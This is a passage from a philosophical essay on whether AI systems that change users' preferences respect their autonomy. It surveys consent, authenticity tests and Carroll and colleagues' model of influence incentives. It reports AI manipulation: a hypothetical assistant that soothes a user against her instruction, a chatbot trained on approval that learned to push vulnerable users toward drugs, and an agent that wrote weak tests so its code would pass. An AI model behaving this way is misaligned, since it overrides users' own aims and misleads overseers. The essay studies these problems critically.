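In Pettigrew's repair, a person is like a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the whole group, so she should not consult only her present values. She scores each possible life by multiplying the value each self in that life would give it by that self's weight, then adding the results.

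She sets the weights herself, within limits. Normally every self gets some weight, and a self may deserve more if it made sacrifices for her or if the decision will especially affect it. She may ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may also favour the selves she identifies with, as people favour their friends and family.

Suppose she gives three quarters of the weight to her present self and one quarter to her future self. In Happy Parent, the scores are:

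- parenthood: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38
- childless life: 12

The childless life scores 12 whatever the weights, because if she stays childless she will go on valuing it at 12. In Unhappy Parent, the scores are:

- parenthood: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99
- childless life: 120

On Pettigrew's revised test, a nudge is legitimate if these weighted scores favour it both before and after the nudge. The person may change the weights in between, usually by giving most weight to the person she has become.

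The revised test rules out the nudge in Unhappy Parent, as he wanted, but it permits the nudge in Happy Parent, which seemed illegitimate at the start. With these numbers, parenthood comes out ahead before the nudge unless she gives her future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. Under this test, a strong enough future preference can outweigh almost any present reluctance.

### A system that can choose how strong the new preference will be

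In Happy Parent, the figure of 128 comes from the woman's bond with her child, and the government cannot adjust it. Pettigrew does not consider an influencer who can, but his example is easy to extend. Suppose an AI system can choose how highly she will value the new life, and call that value v. With the same weights, the change passes the test beforehand if

6 + v/4 > 12, which means v > 24.

A system that can raise her valuation to 20 fails the test, and one that can raise it to 25 passes. Asking her afterwards adds no protection, because if she then gives three quarters of the weight to her new self, the new life scores 2 + 3v/4, which exceeds 12 when v is above about 13.3.

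Stronger initial resistance only means that the system has to produce a stronger preference. If she had valued the new life at −100, v would have to exceed 348. As long as her future self has some weight and v has no upper limit, the system can always pass. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which gains so much more utility from resources than other people do that utilitarians would have to give it all of them. A company with this power could turn its customer's future self into such a monster.

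Researchers have not found any AI system with anything like this control over how strongly people want things. But if a test works only because the influencer is weak, we cannot use it to judge what a powerful influencer is morally permitted to do.

One response is to give no weight to any self that the influencer produced. In Happy Parent, this leaves only the woman's present values, and parenthood loses by 8 to 12. But it gives a worse result in Unhappy Parent, because ignoring the later self means ignoring her unhappiness, and parenthood wins by 128 to 120. It also seems harsh to disregard a person's wishes entirely because somebody has changed her. If someone abducts a child and raises her in another religion, she is entitled to practise that religion as an adult, although her devotion does not justify the abduction. So any discount should apply only to whether the influence was justified,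 not to how others should treat the person afterwards.

A better rule would cap the later self's valuation at the value the person now gives to the life she would otherwise have. In Happy Parent, the 128 would count as 12, so parenthood would score 6 + 3 = 9 and lose. In Unhappy Parent, the later value of 12 is far below the cap of 120, so parenthood would still score 99 and lose. Under this rule, an influencer could never justify moving someone to a life she now ranks lower, however strongly she would come to love it. A change she already wants could still be unjustified if it would leave her much less satisfied.

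The cap would block some changes that would make people better off, since someone may resist what would make her happy. But it restricts only other people's influence over her. If she is deciding for herself whether to adopt, she can count the full 128.

A cap would also help if the influencer could change the weights. If a system could only produce a value of 20, the new life would score 11 against 12 and fail Pettigrew's test. But if the system also got the woman to identify more with her future self, so that she gave that self two fifths of the weight, the new life would score 12.8 and pass. Counting only the weights she set before the influence began would prevent this, but many people have never thought about how much their future selves should count. If she had not, Pettigrew would require strong evidence that she would have chosen weights that favour the nudge.

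Pettigrew finds it surprisingly hard to say why a nudge without such evidence would be wrong. On one common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims and how they came to have them, and someone whose values have changed may well endorse both. His objection is that governments, and perhaps anyone else with great power over people's lives, should not shape people's aims. This objection seems to apply to a company whose assistant advises millions of people every day, and it has the advantage of holding even if the company makes its users content.

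All these calculations assume that we can compare how strongly someone feels at different times. Villiger compares the numbers in decision theory to temperatures, because the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary. To convert one person's numbers to another's scale, we would need at least two points that we knew were equivalent, and he doubts that we have them. The same problem arises between one person's earlier and later selves. If we divided the adoptive mother's values of 4 and 128 by ten, she would make the same choices, but parenthood would score 9.2 instead of 38, and the nudge would fail.

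One possible fix is to rescale every self's values to the same range. No self could then win just by feeling strongly, but this method would again give the wrong answer in Unhappy Parent, because the parent's later 12 would count for as much as her earlier 128.

People do make rough comparisons of this kind. An old man may say, believably, that nothing matters to him now as much as football did when he was twenty. Such comparisons could identify an extreme case like Unhappy Parent, but they could not distinguish a value of 25 from one of 23. The cap is easier to apply because the influence fails the test whenever the person now ranks the new life lower, so nobody has to measure how strongly she would come to feel.

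### Consent after the fact

Later approval might matter as permission, even if it is poor evidence that someone is better off. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Rosemary Carter (1977) argued that the basis for justifying paternalism is actual consent, which can come afterwards. Van De Veer (1979) restates her view in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, writing that it can be enough that the person later consents, or would consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

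In her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter denied that consent is sufficient when someone gains it by "warping" the subject's preferences. That probably excludes Alice's approval, but we still need an account of which changes count as warping.

Van De Veer found it mysterious that a person could give up a right after someone had infringed it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up one's claim to compensation, which people can do afterward. He distinguishes this from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. The owner can be glad and still demand payment for the ruined bag. Similarly, Alice can enjoy being calm and still object to the company having soothed her. A survey showing that customers are happy therefore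 does not show that they have waived any complaint.

Chwang also discusses a scientist who brainwashes people into consenting afterwards. He thinks their opinion before the brainwashing should count for more. This doesn't help children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion, so he adds that consent is suspect if its cause bypassed the person's rational faculties. He points out that brainwashing someone into consenting beforehand would be just as bad, so the problem is not that the consent came afterwards. He leaves open exactly which causes are legitimate.

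Consent after the fact is most convincing when it rests on values that the intervention did not create. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him, so someone seizes him. He will presumably consent once he learns about the bridge, because he already wanted to stay alive. Alice's approval of the soothing, however, depends on values that the soothing gave her.

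### Whether AI could predict what people will approve of

The as-judged-by-themselves test is hypothetical, so somebody has to predict what a person would say under ideal conditions. An AI system that had read years of that person's messages might seem well suited to this. For patients who can no longer decide for themselves, bioethicists have proposed a similar model that would infer their wishes from sources such as their emails and social media posts.

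Villiger argues that such predictions cannot make transformative choices rational. The fact that a woman watches many videos of babies can help a model predict how she would value parenthood only on the assumption that people who watch such videos tend to enjoy being parents. The prediction therefore depends on how other people responded to parenthood and does not reveal her own values about it. She could instead talk to a simulation of herself as a parent, but Villiger sees no reason why this would make her future self less alien to her than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

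His complaint about relying on other people seems too demanding. Doctors use other patients' experience to tell someone how she is likely to feel after an operation, and it would be foolish to ignore an accurate forecast because of where it came from. Villiger has a better argument for cases where the predictions are perfect. Even if the woman knew exactly how her values would change, she would still have to decide how much weight to give her present and future selves, and she could not settle that question about what she ought to do by getting more data.

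Villiger thinks AI can help with more ordinary choices, but he repeats a warning from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that a system can make its predictions more accurate by changing people to fit them. Suppose a streaming service recommends a film that a viewer only moderately enjoys. The service could improve its later predictions by revising its estimate of her taste, or by recommending similar films until she grows to like them.

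If an assistant correctly predicts that Alice will be glad of its influence, that does not show that the assistant understood what she wanted. A better check would be to describe the influence to people who shared her original aims and had never used the assistant, and ask whether they would want it for themselves.

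## Tests of whether a preference is a person's own

The company might say that Alice's calm about food is now her own, wherever it came from. Philosophers have proposed several tests for claims like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competency and authenticity. Alice has competency, so the dispute is over authenticity. The answer may depend on whether we consider what she thinks now, how she came to think it, or her relations with other people.

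### What a person wants to want

Harry Frankfurt's test is based on higher-order preferences. Suppose two people are addicted to the same drug, and one hates his craving while the other is glad of it. When both take the drug, Frankfurt holds that only the second acts on a desire that is his own, because he identifies with it. The identification must be wholehearted, so endorsing a craving while half wishing it would go away isn't enough.

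When Alice told her assistant to hold out against her cravings, she was like the unwilling addict. If the assistant had only strengthened the cravings, it would have failed Frankfurt's test, because she would still have objected to them. But it also removed her objection, so she now wants burgers and is content to want them. A system fails this test only if it leaves the person objecting to the desire it has strengthened. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, and any of them who wished the wanting would stop could disown it. A chatbot that also made them content with the wanting would have passed the test.

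This weakness was known long before chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the standard objection, in which a hypnotist makes someone both have a desire and endorse it. It also discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. She has no mixed feelings about this, so her deference seems to pass the test.

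Frankfurt's test can also be too strict. Most people have traits they disapprove of, such as a short temper, that are still plainly their own. His defenders could say that identifying with a trait only means acknowledging it, but the unwilling addict acknowledges his craving, so he would identify with it too.

### How she would feel about its history

John Christman's test depends partly on where a preference came from. In the early 1990s he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. By 2009 he had replaced resistance with alienation, which "involves feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", as quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *The Politics of Persons*. On this later test, a preference is hers if she would not feel alienated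 from it after reflecting at length, in a variety of circumstances and without distortion, on how she came to have it.

Suppose Alice reads in the log that the assistant tried forty ways of calming her. If she is appalled, her new attitude fails Christman's test, even though she was content with it that morning. To pass, she would also have to feel the same about it in different circumstances, such as in her doctor's waiting room and at dinner time with the assistant open.

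A system could pass the test by changing what she finds alienating. After it had soothed her for a year, she might think that a good product is supposed to manage its users' moods, and the log would not bother her. The philosopher Paul Benson raised a similar objection with the example of a student who does well and has many friends but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorb them.

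Christman can reply that Alice's reflection was distorted. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2020) stresses that endorsement counts only if conditions do not effectively prevent reflection, and doubts that the victims of oppression in such examples meet this requirement. But an assistant could leave Alice's ability to reflect intact and change only the values she reflects with.

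The reviewer objects instead that imaginary reflection demands too little. Someone who had never asked what makes a life good could be fully autonomous, as long as she would not have minded the answer. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman raises the opposite objection to some other theories, which require more self-understanding than most people ever achieve. Both concerns are reasonable, but imaginary reflection has a further problem here. Somebody has to work out how Alice would feel, and the company has the most data about her and the most to gain from a convenient answer.

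### Whether the influence bypassed her judgement

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things too, until her dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values. The two women now have matching desires and would reflect on them in the same way. Mele concludes that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, so the difference must lie in how each woman acquired it.

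Roughly, Mele thinks a person is compelled to have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she is practically unable to shed it, and she did not arrange the bypassing herself. Under the last condition, Omar's new enthusiasm for exercise could be his own even if the method bypassed his judgement, because he asked his assistant to make him want to exercise.

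This test fits Alice's complaint better than the other two. It is also harder to cheat, because nothing the assistant does later can change what it did to her last spring. But a system could pass by influencing her in a different way. Suppose that instead of soothing her, it sends her accurate articles about the harm done by worrying over food. She reads them critically, dismisses the weak ones and gradually relaxes. She used her own judgement throughout, but the assistant selected the evidence. If controlling one's mental life includes some say over what one hears, this may count as bypassing, but then so might much of what schools and newspapers do.

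The test also has trouble with upbringing. A toddler has few capacities to bypass, so on a narrow reading her parents could teach her to worship obedience and easily pass the test. It needs to cover influence that stops such capacities from developing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) similarly says that if indoctrination left people unable to question their own attitudes, their "programmers" would seem to govern them, however well they reasoned from what they had learned.

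### How she stands toward other people

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy partly to explain cases like the Deferential Wife. These accounts hold that autonomy depends on a person's social relationships as well as her psychology, but they differ over which relationships matter.

Andrea Westlund's test is whether someone is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One listens to critics and responds, even if they never convince her, while the other does not engage. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous.

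Benson emphasises a person's sense that she is fit to answer for herself. In one of his examples, a doctor treats his excitable, passionate wife as mentally unstable. Because she trusts him and the medical opinion that supports him, she loses confidence in her judgement, though she reasons as well as before. An assistant that treated Alice's concern for her health as anxiety to be managed could have a similar effect on her.

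Marina Oshana argues that a person is autonomous only if they have actual power over the main affairs of their life. On her account, a medieval serf was not autonomous, even if he was happy with the arrangement, because his lord controlled those affairs.

Westlund's version is probably the easiest for a machine to satisfy. An assistant could coach Alice in answering her friends' objections until she could defend burgers better than they could criticise them. Oshana's is harder to satisfy because changing Alice's mind does not give her more power. But the company could leave every setting under her control, confident that she would no longer want to change any, and then argue that she was in charge.

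Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects to making good social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. Respect for autonomy is supposed to limit paternalism, and she argues that it cannot do so in an unjust world if autonomy is defined this way. If an oppressed woman lacks autonomy by definition, an official who overrides her choices can claim that she had no autonomy to violate. Lonely people who rely on companion apps could lose the same protection. People who escaped from slavery are also a counterexample to such definitions, because they trusted their own judgement while the society around them denied that they had any.

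### The regress

If we suspect that the assistant produced Alice's craving, we can ask whether she endorses it. But the assistant may have produced the endorsement too, and the same doubt applies to whatever she thinks of the endorsement. Philosophers call this the regress problem. It affects any test that uses a further attitude of hers to show that the previous one is her own, including Christman's, because something can also change how she would feel about the log.

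With a real person, the regress would be short, because hardly anyone has a settled opinion about her own approval of her wish to resist burgers. This makes the problem worse, since a manipulator has only a few attitudes to change. A system that changed a person's craving, her attitude to it and her attitude to being influenced would have changed nearly every attitude she had on the matter.

Frankfurt tried to stop the regress in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. He first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". The second approach works particularly badly in a case like Alice's, because the assistant removed her restlessness.

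Even if there is some attitude that nobody could disown, such as the desire to govern oneself, it may not show which actions are a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this desire lies behind everything a person does, it lies behind her compulsive actions too, so it can't distinguish them from the rest. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* instead grounds autonomy in a person's nature as a rationally reflective being, and argues that this theory handles both the regress and manipulation better than its rivals. Sarah Buss and Peter Railton conclude, by contrast, that philosophers should stop explaining autonomy in terms of endorsement or deliberation.

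Mele's approach avoids the regress because it relies on a past event. Brainwashers changed Beth, and that is true whether or not anyone endorses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories externalist because they depend on facts outside the person's present psychology. But Mele must say which histories count as bypassing, and that is difficult to do without already having some idea of what self-government is.

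Some philosophers think the search for such a test is hopeless. Incompatibilists about free will hold that if causes beyond our control fully determine what we want, we don't govern ourselves, whether those causes were brainwashers or ordinary parents. If they are right and our wants do have such causes, then AI that changes our wants doesn't deprive us of wants of our own, because we never had any.

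For everyone else, the regress damages the stronger thesis less than it seems to. It shows that we can't establish that a want is Alice's own from her present attitudes alone. But the assistant either bypassed her judgement last spring or it did not, and we may still be able to tell which from the log. If an AI had shaped someone in this way since infancy, very few of her wants might be her own.

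### Degrees, revision and reasons

Many philosophers think a preference can be a person's own to a greater or lesser degree. Marilyn Friedman discusses a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of her religious beliefs. If those beliefs are what she most deeply cares about, Friedman thinks her choice passes the threshold for autonomy, though it is less autonomous than the choice of someone who rejects such beliefs. Diana Meyers distinguishes the capacity to decide particular matters from the capacity to decide the direction of one's life. Marway's *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?* describes newer accounts that measure autonomy along several dimensions.

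This seems right about Alice, who might have full control over what she orders tonight but very little over how much her health matters to her. The company still has to know, though, whether it may send the burger. An assistant could also change her so gradually that every step stayed above the threshold for valid consent, wherever we set it.

Other philosophers, whose accounts of autonomy stress reasoning, put more weight on whether a person can still revise what she wants when she discovers good reason to. Suppose Alice has stopped worrying about her diet and then gets a bad blood test result. If she starts caring about her diet again, her calm was at least under her control. If she understands the result and feels nothing, her calm fails the test, even if she says she is happy. An advantage of this test is that people can apply it without reconstructing how she became calm.

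Christman rejects the general requirement that people be able to change their commitments, because some commitments define people so deeply that they could not give them up. A devoted father who cannot stop loving his children does not lack autonomy. Christman thinks people need only be able to change what they feel alienated from. This seems sensible, but it makes the test depend again on feelings that a system can alter. An assistant can also keep Alice from revising her views without destroying her ability to do so. For example, she may show it the blood test first, and it may tell her not to worry.

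We could instead reuse the distinction that mattered for Alice's consent, between influence through reasons she can check and other kinds of influence. Investigators can apply it by examining how the system behaved, without having to decide which feelings express her deepest self.

A manipulator can select which true reasons a person sees, as with the articles about worry. A manipulator might even rewire someone to respond sensibly to reasons from then on, and she would pass the test even though her whole outlook came from the rewiring. So a person reading the articles should be able to check how they were selected as well as what they say. She needs to be able to find out why she is getting them and to hear the other side from someone the company does not control.

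### Daniel, Elsa and a love of jazz

Not every good influence consists of reasons. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 essay series, describes Daniel, who falls asleep from boredom at a jazz concert. He suspects he is missing something, since his friend loves jazz, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. Eventually he loves it too, though no argument persuaded him. Ammann explains his motive with the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of "proleptic reasons", which are reasons based on a value that a person can only partly grasp so far.

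Elsa also comes to love jazz, but she does so because she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make sure every member loves jazz. Ammann thinks most people would find Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Both end up loving jazz, so that can't explain the difference, and Ammann judges the process instead. Judging the new value would be confusing, because the change also alters the standards a person judges by.

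Her criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to leave.

A third character, Finley, has no opinion about jazz at first but becomes obsessed after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley did not set out to discover anything, and the platform was pursuing profit and may have exploited compulsive habits, but it did nothing like what the cult did.

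One of several readers who objected in the comments thought that people adopt the values of each new social group all the time, first as a pretence and then sincerely, and that this is usually fine. The same reader also found counterexamples to other criteria. One criterion was that a change is illegitimate if a chemical entering the brain causes it, but antidepressants do that. Another was that a change is legitimate if the person chose it, but someone can choose a medicine without knowing that it will make him ill.

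The reader's best example was a pill that makes Gandhi 1% more like a mass murderer and earns him a million dollars. He takes it voluntarily and knows what it does. But each pill makes him more willing to take the next, and he could end up a murderer having chosen every step. This is a serious problem for the claim that self-determination is enough to make a preference a person's own. Ammann could reply that Gandhi gradually loses the ability to change course, but in one sense he could stop at any time and has only lost the wish to.

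Another commenter argued that being able to change course isn't necessary either. It can be reasonable to cross a hanging bridge even if stopping halfway would risk injury. Similarly, an irreversible change could be acceptable if the person wants it now and would also want it with full information and clear reasoning. Ammann thought this argument had merit but doubted that there is one definite answer to what a person would want under those ideal conditions, or that anyone would know it. She accepted, as a drawback of her caution, that her criterion would normally forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful.

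A third commenter said that people's most fundamental values should never change, and that Ammann was describing changes in how people pursue them. But it would be odd to say that Daniel wanted jazz all along as a means to something else. The commenter conceded that real people don't have fixed fundamental values.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the tests to Daniel, Elsa, an adult who values generosity because her parents taught her to, and someone whose companion app encourages her to grow attached to it. For relational views, the table combines having real control with being able to answer critics.

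| Case | Frankfurt: does she endorse it? | Christman: would its history alienate her? | Mele: did it bypass her judgement? | Relational: how does she stand toward others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upbringing | Usually her own | Usually her own | Her own if she learned to question it | Her own if she could answer back |
| Daniel | His own | His own | His own | His own |
| Elsa | Her own once the cult has won her over | Probably not, if she could reflect away from the cult | Not her own | Not while the cult runs her life |
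| Companion app | Not if she wishes she were less attached | Depends on whether she minds the design | Unclear; guilt trips may bypass it | Doubtful if the app replaces her friends |

All four tests count Daniel's preference as his own, but only Frankfurt's clearly does the same for preferences instilled by a successful cult. The companion app is a harder case because attachment also grows out of pleasant conversation between friends, and nobody thinks friendship bypasses judgement. None of the tests directly considers who profits from the attachment, although that is a large part of why the app's approval ratings are suspect. The user's affection may be her own, and the company may still be unable to cite it in its defence.

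### Changes that never happen

If Alice's assistant had followed her first instruction for thirty years, it would have changed nothing about her. Ammann thinks leaving people unchanged can also be wrong. A society that stopped people from exploring new ways of life would deny them control over the shape of their own lives, even if it left their existing tastes alone. She also adapts an argument from John Stuart Mill. People have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to discover their current mistakes.

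Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse" to explain how the ability can fade without anyone attacking it. What people value guides what they notice. A student who cares about learning will notice an odd book in the library or a question her teacher could not answer. Once she measures learning by her grade average, she has a much clearer idea of what counts, but it excludes things like the odd book. The measure was always imperfect, but she can't correct it without noticing what it leaves out, and she has stopped looking there. The same can happen when people measure health by step counts or friendship by likes.

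Measures are useful. A university, for example, could hardly compare thousands of applicants without grades. Ammann is concerned that AI systems pursue a stated measure more efficiently and in more areas of life. A person reading job applications may see an unusual candidate and realise that the firm was looking for the wrong thing. A system that scores applications against the existing criteria will pass over that candidate faster and more reliably. Likewise, if a man asks his assistant to suggest a hobby and it picks whatever best fits his known tastes, he is less likely to end up like Daniel.

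Ammann's argument is mainly about a mechanism, and she allows that stating values explicitly doesn't always narrow them. Still, her argument reveals a gap in the four tests. Suppose the assistant turns Alice's wish to be healthy into a daily calorie target, and she never discovers that she would have loved long, unhealthy Sunday lunches with her sister. She endorses the target, wouldn't mind learning where it came from, adopted it by her own judgement, and can defend it to anyone. The tests assess only the preferences she has, so they don't detect that she lost the chance to acquire a different one.

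### What this means for design

In 2024 Prunkl applied several of these theories to AI. One of her examples is a member of an ethnic minority in the United States whose feed mostly shows products, songs and videos from white American culture. Each recommendation may be harmless, but over time they could change how she sees herself. Prunkl argues that this undermines her autonomy on Christman's account, because the feed distorts her reflection. She usually can't change the pattern or see what it has left out. (Philosophers also discuss such cases as adaptive preferences.)

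Prunkl distinguishes AI systems that people use as tools to influence others from systems that find their own methods of influence. When researchers altered Facebook feeds to show mostly cheerful or mostly gloomy posts, users' own posts shifted in the same direction, and the software did only what the researchers had planned. YouTube's programmers set its recommender to increase viewing time, and it learned to do this by recommending ever more extreme videos. Rules about use can deal with the first kind, but the second also requires technical work on how systems behave. Prunkl admits that most systems are a bit of both. Alice's assistant is closer to YouTube's recommender, since nobody told it to soothe her.

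She also observes that engineers have ways to measure fairness but none to measure autonomy, and suggests borrowing measures from psychologists. These could help detect pressure that people resent. But if they rely on asking users how free they feel, they would rate Alice as highly autonomous.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, propose as a minimum condition that a person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits her central commitments. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI writing assistant that was secretly biased for or against it. The participants' stated opinions then moved toward the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images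 with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took the AI away.

These results concern opinions and errors, not wants, but they show that people can be influenced without noticing, which is reason enough to include the condition. Awareness can't be all that matters, though, because it may not undo the influence, as with the terminally ill patients and the ticked box.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", small interruptions that get people to reflect on what they are doing. They acknowledge that designers still need evidence that this works. Alice might get a monthly message quoting her first instruction, with a question about whether it still stands. The message should probably come from outside the conversation, because the assistant could easily learn to phrase it soothingly.

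They also want systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift toward the system's. This would help people whose values most chatbots represent badly, but it could worsen the narrowing that Nguyen describes. An assistant that perfectly fit Daniel's tastes before the concerts would never play him jazz. An assistant could instead follow his existing tastes when it buys things for him, but include some ideas that don't match his profile when he asks for suggestions, and tell him that they don't match.

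## Which of a user's changing preferences an AI should serve

When Alice asks her AI assistant for a burger, it has to do something, whichever of her wants are most her own. One reply to the argument that AI takes away the authority of preferences is that Alice's preferences can still guide the assistant, as long as its developer specifies which ones. They might be the preferences she had when she installed it, the ones she has today, the ones she will have next year, or the ones she would have had without it.

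In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained that an AI rewarded for satisfying a user's future preferences can either give her more of what she wants or change her so that she wants things it can easily supply. If changing her earns more reward, training will tend to produce that behaviour even if nobody programs it. Russell's example was social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks does better if its users become more predictable.

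### A model of a person who can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, known as the horizon. Engineers who use the reward function to represent what a user wants assume that she wants the same things throughout.

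Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the user has a state of mind, written θ, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same event can be scored differently depending on which state of mind is used to judge it. For example, soothing Alice might be worth −5 to the Alice who installed the assistant and 8 to the calm Alice who comes later (the numbers are invented), and somebody has to decide which score to include in the total.

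Sometimes it makes no difference which of a user's preferences an AI serves. If Alice takes up jazz, she will probably want the same things from her calendar app as before. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy for the AI is best under every set of preferences the user could come to have.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the no-influence baseline, which is how the user's state of mind would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy influences the user if it makes any course her state of mind might take more or less likely than it would be under that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences her. The definition includes side effects, so it covers the soothing assistant even if the assistant never represented Alice's feelings as something to change.

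An engineer who treats Alice's state of mind as one more fact about the world, and uses a single reward function that takes it into account, still has to choose one score for soothing her. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring a whole history of events and states of mind can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process, but somebody has to choose the way of scoring first.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

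At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which turns him back. The scores are as follows.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob uses his own scores to judge the other's life as well as his own. Bob as he is now would not want the content even if he became a believer, and the believer would want it even if he stopped believing. Never showing it is the best policy by the current Bob's scores, and always showing it is the best by the believer's, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

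Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at the time. The first video scores −100 because Bob has not yet been converted when he judges it, and every later one scores 100. Over two steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The advantage of conversion grows by 90 with each further step, so a system with a horizon of more than two steps gets the highest total by converting him and showing him these videos at every step.

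Converting Bob would produce a higher total score even if he became a much less enthusiastic convert. If he then valued each video at only 11, the total would be higher after 111 steps, which is less than four months at one video a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result (their Theorem 1) for a model with two states of mind and a change that is certain and permanent. If the person's average score after the change could be higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the total will change the person.

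We can use Bob's scores from before and after conversion to decide the matter only if we can compare them, which is as doubtful here as it was for the woman deciding whether to adopt. If Bob dreaded conversion, he might score it far below −100 to outweigh all the videos he would later enjoy. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each could keep responding to the other with more extreme ones.

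Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, as to Bob. Her AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores the nudge at −100, but when energised, she scores it at 100 and would want it even on days when she was tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can produce both results. To treat the two cases differently, a developer has to use some other fact, such as that exercise is healthy, or that the trainer openly encourages Diana while Bob isn't told that the feed is influencing him.

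### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Converting Bob brings a benefit only after more than two steps, so a developer could make the system plan only one step ahead. This removes some incentives, as with the recommender system that optimizes only for the next click, and it also prevents training from producing methods of influence that take many steps.

But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the site recommends afterwards. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because the later loss falls outside its horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

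In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents to maximise only the immediate reward for each action, which included an overseer's judgement of how useful the action was likely to be later. This stopped a coding agent from writing weak tests in one step so that its program could pass them in the next. The method cannot prevent influence that takes only one step, such as a chatbot flattering someone in a single reply, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. It may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the AI systems of the time.

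Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave it a good rating if it supported them. Although the chatbot had started with safety training and gave only one reply per conversation, it soon learned to encourage users to give in.

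The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond well to encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent on it, and gave everyone else sensible advice. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce harm that a developer would miss by looking at the average user. It doesn't show a chatbot creating a desire, because the researchers had written the vulnerability into the simulated users, who already wanted the drugs.

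### Eight rules for whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give a system. In the table, Bob starts out unconverted.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each step, as she is then | Converts him if there are more than two steps | It pays to turn people into whoever gives higher scores |
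| Final | The user's at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer believing | It can lock people in or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | It offers no improvement on how she would have developed, and can still push her |
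| Constrained real-time | The user's at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Leaves him alone | It forbids helpful influence too |
| Myopic | The user's now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer believing | It permits clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged | That of one chosen state of mind | Depends on the state of mind | Somebody has to choose it |
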